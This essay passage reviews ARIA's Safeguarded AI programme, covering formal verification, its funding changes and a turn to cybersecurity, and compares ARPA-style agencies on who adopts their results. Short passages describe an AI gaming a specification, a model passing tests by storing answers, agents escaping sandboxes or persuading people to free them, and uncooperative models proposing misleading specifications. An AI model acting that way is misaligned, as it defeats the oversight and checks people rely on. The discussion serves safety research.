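Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, whereas the world model has to cover every way things could go wrong. The model also has to be simple enough for people to audit, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range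 of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The history of CompCert, a verified compiler that translates programs into machine code, supports this. Researchers found 325 bugs in various compilers by testing them on random programs, and a few were in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues report that these were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. The assumptions about these parts had failed, but engineers knew to look there for errors. Six years of computing time turned up no wrong translations in the verified part.

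### If the specification misses something

Dalrymple's first skeptic claims that nobody can write down what safety means in the real world. Suppose the plant's neighbors start to get sick at a level of 50, but the specification refers only to 100. The first possible value above 50 is 64, and the chance of reaching it is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. The controller would still pass because it meets the specification.

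Somebody can correct that number once they notice the mistake. A larger danger is that the controller might keep the risk level low by doing something the specification doesn't forbid, such as dumping waste in a river. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. An AI that is better at optimizing is more likely to find such gaps.

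They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but the other approaches don't promise a guarantee. A more useful reply is that work can start with narrow specifications, such as one requiring that a DNA synthesizer provably can't make certain pathogens. They also expect AI to help by criticizing draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree.

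The examples given for this approach show how much the difficulty of writing a specification varies. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a goal that isn't defined formally. The approach looks promising for power grids and software but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

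Even with a precise specification, people must still decide how much risk is acceptable. ARIA funded six teams to work on this and related questions, according to its list of recipients. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law.

### What proofs cost

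Fisher and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much work such proofs take. The core of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. The seL4 team needed two person-years to design and write the software, 11 to prove it correct and nine to improve the team's tools. According to a 2006 estimate, fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in such methods.

The plant's proof took one line because a single number described the whole plant. A power grid has an enormous number of interacting parts, and its controller might be a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and they mainly propose having AI produce them. This AI could interact only with proof software, and its knowledge would be limited to mathematics and computer science, which would give it little opportunity to cause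 harm.

Engineers could also avoid proving anything about the network itself. In a design that Dalrymple describes, a verifier lets the controller take an action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over. The engineers need to prove only that the backup works. This resembles the HACMS decision to verify the flight controls and isolate everything else.

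Progress in AI since 2024 has weakened this objection. ARIA's revised thesis cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, a job that could have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Rewriting a program doesn't prove it correct, but Fisher and colleagues recommend writing new code and its proof together because this is easier than verifying existing code. That advice becomes much easier to follow if AI can rewrite programs quickly. However, making proofs easier to produce would not have helped the plant's engineers discover that the true probability was 0.4.

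### Competing with systems that have no proof

Dalrymple also set out to refute two economic claims, that provably safe AI would perform too poorly to compete and that companies would buy ordinary AI anyway. Suppose another firm offers the plant a controller without a proof, under which the true probability of doubling is only 0.3. The chance of reaching 100 is then (3/7)⁷, or about 0.3 percent, so this controller is safer than the proven one even if the proven one's world model is right. A certificate gives an upper limit on the risk, and a system without one may be safer or far more dangerous. A buyer might reasonably choose the unproven controller based on its track record.

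Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the expense is a one-time cost. Once experts have written good specifications and developed the tools, verifying the next system should be much cheaper, whereas a developer has to repeat a full set of tests for every new model. Dalrymple also planned to start in areas where companies hesitate to use AI because they can't rely on it.

HACMS's performance results were somewhat encouraging. The pilot aboard the Boeing helicopter noticed no difference in handling with the new software. Verified software is usually somewhat slower, though. On a standard test of sending messages between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified competitor. Fisher and colleagues explain that researchers tend to stop optimizing once the speed is good enough, because each optimization needs its own proof.

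Dalrymple didn't expect provably safe AI to outcompete unrestricted AI on economic value alone. In his scenario for a successful program, systems with guarantees deliver only about 17 percent of the value of unrestricted AI for ten years. Developers would therefore have to agree to hold back, and he thought governments and companies might do so if they could see a safe way forward.

### Why states might agree to use gatekeepers

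He supported this hope with a simple game between two rivals, who could be states or companies. Each chooses either the safe route, which uses superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, or the mainstream route. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI and no catastrophe, and 0 means a catastrophe. The table shows the first player's expected payoff.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
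|---|---|---|
| Choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival plays safe, the best response is to play safe too, since 0.66 is more than 0.51. But if the rival goes mainstream, playing safe is the worst choice. The outcomes where both play safe or both go mainstream are stable because neither player wants to switch alone. With these numbers, a state should play safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same.

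This is why proof certificates could matter in diplomacy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have worked partly because each side could check on the other. A state could use a certificate to show a rival that its AI meets an agreed specification, and Dalrymple notes that cryptography could let it do so without revealing the system's details.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that mainstream AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Dalrymple chose this figure because it was the least confident one available, not because evidence supported it. If the chance were 20 percent, the payoff for choosing mainstream AI against a rival that chose safe AI would be about 0.79, and mainstream would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both players would then choose mainstream and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The better choice switches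 at about 34 percent, so the argument works only for governments that already think mainstream AI is extremely dangerous.

A certificate also covers only the system a state presents, so it can't rule out that the state is secretly running another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest data centers that provably obey limits on computing, which could make a secret system harder to run. States would still have to agree to use them and find a way to check for undeclared data centers.

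## Safeguarded AI in practice, 2024 to 2026: cancellations, changes of aim and results

ARIA started Safeguarded AI in mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. By late 2026 it had cancelled the program's largest award, dropped a second round of funding for AI products in fields such as energy, and made software security the main use for the program's tools. The total budget was still £59 million.

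| Date | What ARIA did | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Began the program, starting with theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year |
| February 2025 | Opened a call for software and interface teams | £14.2m |
| April 2025 | Had nine Applications teams in place | – |
| June 2025 | Opened a call for one Machine Learning organization | £18m |
| Autumn 2025 | Cancelled Machine Learning and moved its money to tooling | £18m |
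| Early 2026 | Dropped the second phase of Applications | – |
| By April 2026 | Replaced David Dalrymple with Nora Ammann as Programme Director | – |
| May 2026 | Published a new thesis and opened a cybersecurity call | £20m |
| By December 2026 | Funded eight cybersecurity projects | £22m |

ARIA also renumbered the technical areas in May 2026. Scaffolding became Tooling (TA1), and Applications moved from TA3 to TA2, which had been Machine Learning.

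The announced sums of £21.1 million originally for Scaffolding, £18 million moved there and £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £61.1 million, which exceeds the £59 million budget even before counting the nine Applications teams. Either some awards cost less than their ceilings or some of the money comes from outside that budget.

### The first teams

ARIA had expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects. By August 2026 it listed 22, of which 15 were active and seven were closed. The list doesn't show whether each closed project finished or ARIA stopped it. One award, for Sam Staton's work on probability, was worth £682,000, according to the University of Oxford. The theory teams were supposed to produce one dissertation-length document together, defining the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

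ARIA then looked for three to six teams to turn this theory into software. It also chose nine teams to prepare applications. Oxford researchers led two of these nine teams (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

The Machine Learning organization was central to the plan and would have approved the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and taken over their code in 2027. In his call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a British nonprofit because he didn't expect a company or a university to meet his standards for governance and security. Applicants could write up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on how the organization would work. They also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders, and ideally letters from researchers who had agreed to join if the bid won.

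### How ARIA stopped the £18 million award

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He had told Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and Antony Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not choose nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, approved the decision in a call.

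Dalrymple gave no date for these conversations in the interview, but he recalled that applications were about to close. The deadline in the call was 1 October 2025, so ARIA probably made the decision in September. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals, but anyone else working on a bid did so at their own expense.

Dalrymple's main reason was that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. If general models could soon do much of the work, a specialized team would add much less. He said that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same. He didn't give a figure for his earlier forecast.

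METR's figures support him. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have grown to only about 80 minutes by August 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, but a full 20 percent reduction would still leave GPT-5 at about 170 minutes, more than twice the trend.

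Results on proofs are more relevant, because a model can write working programs without being able to prove anything about them. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications. Given only a specification, off-the-shelf models produced a verified program for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The figures were 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

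A more striking result came in 2026. As Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a team at the organization behind the Lean language used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite the widely used file-compression program zlib in Lean. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This kind of machine-checked proof about real software is close to what the Machine Learning organization would have worked on. But the theorem covers only files that the program itself has compressed, so engineers would need a different theorem for malformed files sent by an attacker.

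These results give good reason to doubt that ARIA should pay £18 million for AI that searches for proofs. The case for dropping the rest of the award is weaker, because the organization would also have trained controllers that engineers could verify, and a proof that zlib works is poor evidence that anyone can prove a power grid will stay stable.

The schedule was another reason to hesitate, though ARIA didn't give it. The winner would have had only 2026 and 2027 to found a nonprofit, hire leading researchers, build a secure facility and do the research. Even with slower progress elsewhere, this was a very ambitious use of £18 million.

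### What a review panel would have done

A panel would probably have carried on. It was due to review proposals by 27 October and notify applicants on 17 November. The published criteria covered the team's ability to do the research, its organization, its motivation and the benefit to Britain, but not whether the research was still needed. A panel could therefore have followed them faithfully and funded an excellent team to do redundant work.

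Applicants had to predict their results while allowing for general progress in AI, so a careful reviewer might have noticed from their predictions that the award no longer made sense. But the reviewer, unlike Dalrymple, would have had no obvious way to move the £18 million to tooling.

The manager's advantage was still smaller than it looks. Ordinary funders can cancel funding calls too, and if Dalrymple had let the selection run, he might have rejected everyone two months later. He also admitted that stopping early hadn't occurred to him until Rowstron suggested it. A program manager can become as attached to a process as a committee can. Rowstron's freedom to ask an awkward question mattered as much here as Dalrymple's formal power to stop.

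A panel might also have demanded more evidence for the change. Nobody outside ARIA had to agree that general models would soon do the work, and the new thesis didn't appear until about eight months later.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of Applications. It had planned to narrow the applications to two to four areas in July, and the teams in those areas would then have built full products. Instead, the nine teams would finish their first-phase projects, and ARIA would consider extending a few.

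ARIA's explanation is based on how Dalrymple had expected companies to release AI. In his plan, the most powerful models would stay inside a secure facility, and products such as a grid controller would leave it only after passing the gatekeeper. The applications would show governments and companies that this was a realistic alternative to offering everyone a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA now thinks events have disproved the hope that developers might hold back risky models.

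In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She offers no evidence, and the interview she refers readers to doesn't discuss it. The claim is plausible, but it is a political judgment, and outsiders can't check it the way they can check the claim about AI progress.

If Ammann is right, a change of aim follows fairly naturally, because a gatekeeper reduces the danger from advanced AI only if most developers use one, while a verified firewall protects the water company that installs it whatever anyone else does. But the argument doesn't explain why ARIA should stop developing controllers for power grids. For ARIA's reasons, the demonstration is less useful as a model for treaties, but it is no less useful to a grid operator, who still needs to know whether an AI controller is safe even if the public can talk to a powerful chatbot.

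The argument for focusing on cybersecurity is that it is urgent. According to the call, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Another model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, while a fix, Ammann points out, removes only one and takes time to reach every user.

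ARIA estimates that a robust defense would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. This figure covers only attacks through flaws in code, which ARIA puts at 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves methods such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. The estimate is very generous, because if software became much harder to attack, criminals would presumably put more effort into tricking people, and part of the benefit would disappear.

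### Eight-week sprints

The call was for three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify software, and one "Red Team", which tries to break it. Each Blue Team would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. They work in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks, the Blue Teams build a component and prove that it meets its specification.
- For one week, the Red Team attacks every component and documents what it finds.
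- In the last week, the Blue Teams study the attacks and agree on their next target with ARIA.

A team that started on 1 September 2026 could complete eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles. That maximum is around half of a typical award. In DARPA's HACMS program the main cost of a proof was expert labor, and ARIA is betting that computing can replace much of that labor.

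The short cycles suit a field that changes this quickly. If AI gets better at proofs, a team can choose a harder target two months later, without waiting for a new grant. The weakness is that the Red Team has only one week to test all the teams' components, whereas HACMS's attackers usually had six. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout and use AI too, which should help, but finding nothing in a week would still be weaker evidence of security than HACMS produced.

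ARIA ended up funding eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, though it may fund no one in a given round.

### A database that checks proofs

Tooling now gets the money that would have paid for Machine Learning. Dalrymple had designed Tooling mainly for controllers of physical systems, but Ammann wants it to cover software, computer chips and scientific models as well, and to let large numbers of AI agents work on the same proof.

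The theory teams are looking for a common language in which engineers can express and combine different kinds of models. A model of a power grid needs equations for the physics, probabilities for the weather and logic for the software, and today each of these has its own notation. Ammann compares such a language to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

The software teams would build a database in which storing a claim and checking its proof are the same step. In the example of the industrial plant whose risk level doubles or halves, an AI agent might store a proof that the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, while an engineer working on a separate copy raises the probability of doubling from 1/3 to 0.4. The database would compare the meaning of the two changes and report that the model no longer supports the 1 percent limit. Ordinary tools for merging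 edits compare lines of text, so they might accept both changes.

Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions. Another group of teams is therefore working on ways for people to review these, such as software that points out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

The Machine Learning organization was supposed to maintain the code after the program ended. Since Machine Learning was cancelled, nobody has clearly taken over that job, and Ammann lists maintenance of the toolkit among her open questions.

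### What the teams have delivered

The clearest example among the first applications is SAILS, a project on drug supply chains led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the startup HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. It then built a library of mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

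The 80 interviews are a good way to find out what a specification should contain. But the original aim was an AI system that outperforms existing operations and comes with a proof, and ARIA hasn't reported that SAILS has such a system. A useful result would include the property the team had proved and a comparison with a company's current planning method on cost and on-time drug delivery.

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the funded projects, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* in April 2026. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that shrinks as a system runs, which shows that the system settles down. Engineers can often find one for a single machine but not for a whole grid, so they want to combine the functions of the parts.

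Proofs about separate parts of a grid are hard to combine because parts that are stable on their own can be unstable together. Suppose two parts have voltage errors of size x and y. At each step, each part removes half of its own error but picks up a fifth of its neighbor's. The new errors are 0.5x + 0.2y and 0.2x + 0.5y, which add up to 0.7(x + y). The total falls by 30 percent per step, so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the pair. If each part instead picked up three-fifths of its neighbor's error, the total would grow by 10 percent per step, although each part would still be stable on its own. A method for combining proofs has to distinguish these cases without analyzing the entire grid at once.

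Mathematics like this is necessary for the larger systems Ammann has in mind, but it is several steps from a product. The theory teams were due to give the software teams a full definition of their languages in September 2026. That document will be a better measure of progress than the number of papers, because the software depends on it.

The Red Team's reports will be the closest thing to an independent assessment, though ARIA pays for them and they cover only the cybersecurity projects. They would be much more useful if ARIA published them, including the successful attacks.

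### Two Programme Directors and an apparent vacancy

Safeguarded AI began as Dalrymple's project. He wrote its first thesis and led it for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents his handover to Ammann as the agency's model working as intended, with programs that outlive their founders.

The handover was probably easier because it changed little. Nora Ammann wrote in *New Executive Team and Board* that Dalrymple had encouraged her to apply to ARIA, where she became his technical specialist in 2024. She had previously co-founded and run PIBBSS, an AI safety research organization. She took part in the conversation that ended the Machine Learning award, and ARIA acknowledged that she had "effectively been running" the program alongside Dalrymple. He stayed on as technical advisor. The handover gave the program continuity but didn't bring in an outsider who might have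 questioned the whole approach.

It is unclear who leads the program now. ARIA's program page listed Ammann as Programme Director on 15 October 2026, but by 2 December it no longer profiled her or anyone else in that role, though it still carried the announcement of her appointment. It listed Agustín Martínez Suñé, a formal verification researcher, as Science + Technology Lead, a title Ammann had held before her promotion. ARIA doesn't appear to have named a successor, and Ammann may have left, moved to another post or gone on leave.

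A vacancy would matter more here than in an ordinary grant scheme because the cybersecurity teams need the program team's approval for a new target every eight weeks, and ARIA still has to decide whether to open another call for applications in 2027. If Ammann has left, she led the program for well under a year, and her successor will have about a year before it ends.

### Whether ARIA tested the original idea

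On a favorable reading, ARIA did what an ARPA-style agency is supposed to do when its manager saw that circumstances had changed, stopped an £18 million award before signing a contract and moved the money to something more useful. On a less favorable reading, he and his successor changed the aims so much that the program can no longer be judged a failure by its original ones. Dalrymple had set out to refute three claims by skeptics, so one way to assess the program is to check what happened to each test.

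| Skeptics' claim | Original test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Languages and tools for world models and specifications | Still under way, with more money |
| Provably safe systems can't compete economically | A system with guarantees that outperforms existing operations | No full product for a physical system planned; some evidence may come from verified software |
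| Nobody would use them | Deployed products in energy, transport, telecoms or healthcare | Adoption of security software |

The first claim will get a fairer test than before, but the second will barely be tested, because the hard part was proving something about an AI that acts in the physical world. If the cybersecurity teams succeed, they will have shown that AI can help verify programs. HACMS already showed that verified software can resist attackers, so the new result would be about cost and scale.

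The decision on Machine Learning therefore looks good, but the decision on Applications is harder to judge. ARIA could have funded one physical application to the end, perhaps from the best of the nine first-phase teams. This would have used about an eighth of the £22 million if it had received £2.75 million, the average for the cybersecurity projects. Even a failure would have been informative, and ARIA's law encourages it to take such risks. Ammann still wants to return to physical systems as the tools mature, but little time remains.

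### What remains of AI safety

A research program that secures ordinary software can still reduce the danger from AI by making attacks harder, whether a criminal uses an AI to find flaws or an AI system attacks by itself. Proofs can also help to contain AI agents. If engineers prove that a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, has no flaw of a certain kind, no agent can escape that way, however capable it is. An agent could still persuade a person to let it out, or misuse access it legitimately has.

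Dalrymple also thinks the toolkit could be useful in training AI. Developers often reward a model for writing code that passes tests, and the model may learn to pass them without doing the task. For instance, a sorting program could pass ten tests by storing the ten correct answers, but it couldn't pass a proof checker that requires it to sort every possible list. Training with proofs would remove this kind of cheating to the extent that the specification is complete.

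ARIA now intends to publish the toolkit, which is nearly the opposite of the secrecy planned for the Machine Learning organization. It hopes that leading AI companies will train their models with the toolkit. The open version will reach far more users, but it could also make those models more capable in general, and ARIA cannot control how companies use them.

The toolkit doesn't require anyone to trust an AI's proofs, but Ammann writes that its usefulness depends on how "aligned and reliable" the AI systems are. An uncooperative model could propose misleading specifications or do poor work. So the program still needs other people's research into why AI systems do or don't behave as intended.

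### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds that research. It is run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the fund had over £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round for that summer.

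| | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £22m | Over £27m |
| Projects | 8 | 60 |
| Average per project | £2.75m | At most about £450,000 |
| Direction | ARIA's program team, with a new target every eight weeks | Expert advisory board |
| Approach | Formal verification with AI | Many approaches to making AI act as intended |
| Support beyond money | Red Team, contacts with possible users | Computing, mentoring by the institute's scientists |

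The average for the Alignment Project is an upper limit, because some of the £27 million may be for the second round.

With 60 smaller projects, the Alignment Project is much less exposed to a single wrong assumption. If progress in AI makes one project pointless, the fund loses a few hundred thousand pounds. ARIA had been about to put £18 million into one organization, so it needed someone who could stop the award. The fund's weakness is that 60 teams with different methods won't produce a working system unless someone does the program manager's job of connecting their work.

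A broad fund seems the better choice while researchers disagree about which methods will make AI safe. A program manager is more useful once a method is promising enough to have a measurable goal, such as verifying a firewall within eight weeks. Neither scheme has produced results that would test this view. The Alignment Project also depends on AI companies that have an interest in how its research turns out. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the February total, and Anthropic is another backer.

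The two schemes are partners. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA among the Alignment Project's backers. Yoshua Bengio, Safeguarded AI's Scientific Director, is on the fund's advisory board.

ARIA has a second program on AI assurance, Scaling Trust, led by Alex Obadia. It aims to let AI agents negotiate with each other and check each other's claims on behalf of people who may not trust one another. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA planned to fund four to six teams building open-source tools, three research centers, and four to 12 further teams doing fundamental research. Part of their task is to turn security that people have only tested into security that they can prove.

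Safeguarded AI moved into the same opportunity space, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", in the summer of 2026. It had previously been in "Mathematics for Safe AI".

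## Who uses the results: agencies with and without a buyer in government

ARIA can pay a team to verify a firewall, but it can't make a water company install one. DARPA can't order the US Air Force to fly a new aircraft either, but both belong to the same department, which buys a great deal of equipment and will sometimes pay for the first, expensive version of a new technology. Some writers on innovation think this in-house buyer has contributed as much to DARPA's results as its program managers have. If they are right, a government that copies only DARPA's use of program managers leaves out an equally important part of the model.

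### What an in-house buyer provides

A buyer provides money while a technology is still too expensive for everyone else. Suppose a pilot plant can make the materials scientist's kilnless cement for $300 a ton. A full-size plant could match ordinary cement at $150, but builders won't pay double in the meantime, so nobody finances the larger plant. An air force might pay $300 if the cement let it repair a runway in an hour, and its orders would keep the pilot plant open. Bonvillian calls this support an "extended pipeline". The Defense Department can pay for the prototype, the demonstration and often the first products, whereas the Energy Department doesn't buy the technology ARPA-E funds.

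A buyer also knows what it needs. *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), by a former Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes three ways DARPA learns this from the armed services. Officers who understand technology work at DARPA for a time and then return to their service, the services share the cost of some projects, and they often test the prototypes. ARPA-E and ARPA-H are further from their users, because energy companies deliver electricity and the medical industry delivers treatments. The article concludes that civilian agencies need other ways to find out what people could adopt. It slightly overstates the contrast for health, since ARPA-H's parent department also runs Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, and so pays for many treatments that it doesn't deliver.

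Having a customer in the same department didn't guarantee that DARPA's work would be used. Bonvillian notes that the military services at first resisted precision weapons, drones and stealth aircraft, and that a series of defense secretaries pushed them to adopt all three. DARPA's advantage may therefore come more from the defense secretary's power to overrule the services than from being in the same department as them. An energy secretary has no such power over an electric utility.

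Having an in-house buyer explains DARPA's success with stealth aircraft better than its success in computing. In computing, by Bonvillian's account, DARPA worked largely outside the Pentagon's established systems and helped build up new private companies. He doesn't think the lack of such a buyer is fatal for ARPA-E, which he thinks has adapted the model successfully. He discloses that he helped set up ARPA-E, and he testified in Congress on the law that created it.

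### "No, we don't need another ARPA"

Paschkewitz and Patt (2023), two former DARPA program managers, make a broader objection in *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*. They argue that the United States should worry less about producing breakthroughs and more about "diffusion capacity", the ability to adopt inventions and spread them through the economy. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that in the late 1800s the country lagged behind Europe's great powers in creating innovations but grew quickly because it spread them so well.

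They think that several links between the laboratory and the market have since weakened. Universities reward researchers for citations. Venture capitalists want very high returns within five to ten years, which suits software and biotechnology but not most hardware. After they lost money in the clean energy boom of the late 2000s, their investment in the field had collapsed by 2016. A company that wants to build its first factory often needs more money than they will invest and is too risky for a bank to lend to. Large corporate laboratories, where inventors worked with people who knew what the business needed, have mostly disappeared. Another ARPA would produce more prototypes but would not fix these problems in bringing them to market.

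Their main remedies are these:

- **Published engineering data.** In the 1920s and 1930s a federal aviation committee, NACA, tested wing shapes and published the results as tables and blueprints that any company's engineers could use. Paschkewitz and Patt want similar institutions for fields such as materials and clean energy.
- **Industry consortia.** Their example is SEMATECH, in which American chip companies and the Defense Department worked on shared technical problems from the late 1980s.
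- **Advance market commitments.** A government could promise to buy 100,000 tons of kilnless cement at $300. It would pay $15 million more than for ordinary cement, and only if somebody delivered the product.
- **Blended finance.** The government invests alongside private investors or guarantees their loans, which reduces what they can lose.

Paschkewitz and Patt support all this with history and their own experience, but they don't compare the gains from such measures with the gains from a new ARPA. If an in-house buyer is what matters, DARPA should have much less trouble than ARPA-E in getting its results adopted, but if the whole economy has become worse at turning prototypes into products, as Paschkewitz and Patt argue, DARPA should be struggling too.

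There are some signs that it is. Bonvillian thinks the decline of American manufacturing and the retreat of venture capital from hardware threaten DARPA as well as the agencies modeled on it. DARPA also hired the head of ARPA-E's technology-to-market team to do the same job there. This suggests that the Defense Department was not buying everything useful that DARPA produced, though DARPA may just have wanted more commercial products from its research.

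### The case for doing without a buyer

*A Focus on Diffusion Capacity* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) includes a reply to Paschkewitz and Patt from the chief executive of Speculative Technologies, a private ARPA-style organization. The chief executive points out that DARPA led the creation of SEMATECH, one of their examples, and argues that program managers are supposed to do whatever the mission requires, so they can work on manufacturing or find a large company as a partner. But the chief executive adds that private agencies may do better, because government ones now face so much scrutiny and so many set procedures.

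The writer has an interest in that conclusion, and a private agency has no in-house buyer either. It can at least work across borders, so it doesn't have to find its users in one country. *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions the ability to work across borders as an advantage in discussing the health funder Wellcome Leap.

The chief technology officer of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, nearly reverses the original argument. An agency with an in-house customer funds what that customer needs, and wider use comes second, so the officer wants technologies such as AI and biotechnology to have an ARPA that isn't tied to one department's mission. The head of technology transfer at Columbia University agrees with most of Paschkewitz and Patt's remedies but thinks inventors need more help at every step, including better access to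 prototyping equipment and simpler deals for startups.

All of them generalize from a handful of agencies. Russell (2023), who had worked at such agencies for 11 years, wrote in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* that there are too few of them to show which features matter, although there are "plenty of opinions".

### What the agencies do instead

The most systematic comparison is Renaissance Philanthropy's benchmark of six agencies, prepared for the Dutch government. It draws on published documents and interviews, some with former staff. The table summarizes its findings on who can adopt each agency's results.

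| Agency | Who can adopt the results | How the agency helps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Armed services | Finds a military sponsor early | Each service makes its own purchasing decisions |
| IARPA | Intelligence agencies | Involves them from the start; pays for independent tests | It can't deploy anything itself |
| ARPA-E | Energy companies and utilities | Market advisers; scale-up grants | Little influence over buyers, investors or regulation |
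| ARPA-H | Hospitals, insurers, companies | Flexible contracts; a network of partners | Approval, insurance coverage and hospital routines |
| ARIA | Varies by program | Outside "Activation Partners" | Its methods are still developing |
| SPRIND | Mostly private markets | Staged competitions; equity | State-aid and procurement rules |

Renaissance Philanthropy calls a buyer's involvement "a strong predictor of transition success" when the buyer is a government, or when regulation and infrastructure dominate a field. This is plausible, but it is an informed judgment. The benchmark was designed to compare how the agencies work rather than how well their programs did, and it has no figures on how often anyone adopted an agency's results.

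Renaissance Philanthropy also promotes the model it was comparing. On the page for its training course, *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*, it writes that it sees many opportunities to promote such programs in government agencies. It runs the course with ARIA and SPRIND, two of the six agencies, according to *BiTS Americas Applications*. This interest is a reason for caution about its praise for independent program managers, but less so about the finding on buyers, which makes the model look harder to copy.

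Figures on adoption are scarce, and the two best known come from the agencies themselves. IARPA's director told Bonvillian in 2017 that 70 percent of programs past their midpoint had passed at least one technology to an intelligence agency. ARPA-E reported the same year that 45 of its roughly 475 project teams, about 9 percent, had raised private money, $1.25 billion in total. IARPA has government customers and ARPA-E doesn't, so the gap seems to favor agencies with a buyer in government.

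But the two agencies were counting different things. If an IARPA program has five teams, each with an independent 20 percent chance of producing something that an agency takes up, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. So IARPA's figure could reflect a success rate of only about one team in five. At ARPA-E, another 60 teams had continued with other government support. If none of them also raised private money, 105 teams, or 22 percent, had found funding for their next step. More than half of all the projects were still running. Neither figure measures how many people used the technology.

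ARPA-E has tried the widest range of substitutes for a buyer in its own department. It gives teams market advisers and holds an annual summit where they can meet investors. Its staff also look for chances for teams to use the Defense Department's test sites and sell to that department. Bonvillian describes a "halo effect", in which investors treat an ARPA-E award as a sign of quality. Later studies of ARPA-E's companies looked at the award as a whole, so they can't show the separate effects of the advisers, the summit and the scale-up grants.

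SPRIND's loans and equity help a company survive until it finds customers, but they don't provide customers. Its Challenges pay for research without committing anyone to buy the product. EU law also allows an "innovation partnership", a single contract that covers development and the later purchase. A German ministry that wanted a product could use one to become the buyer that SPRIND lacks. It is too early to tell who will use the results of ARPA-H and ARIA.

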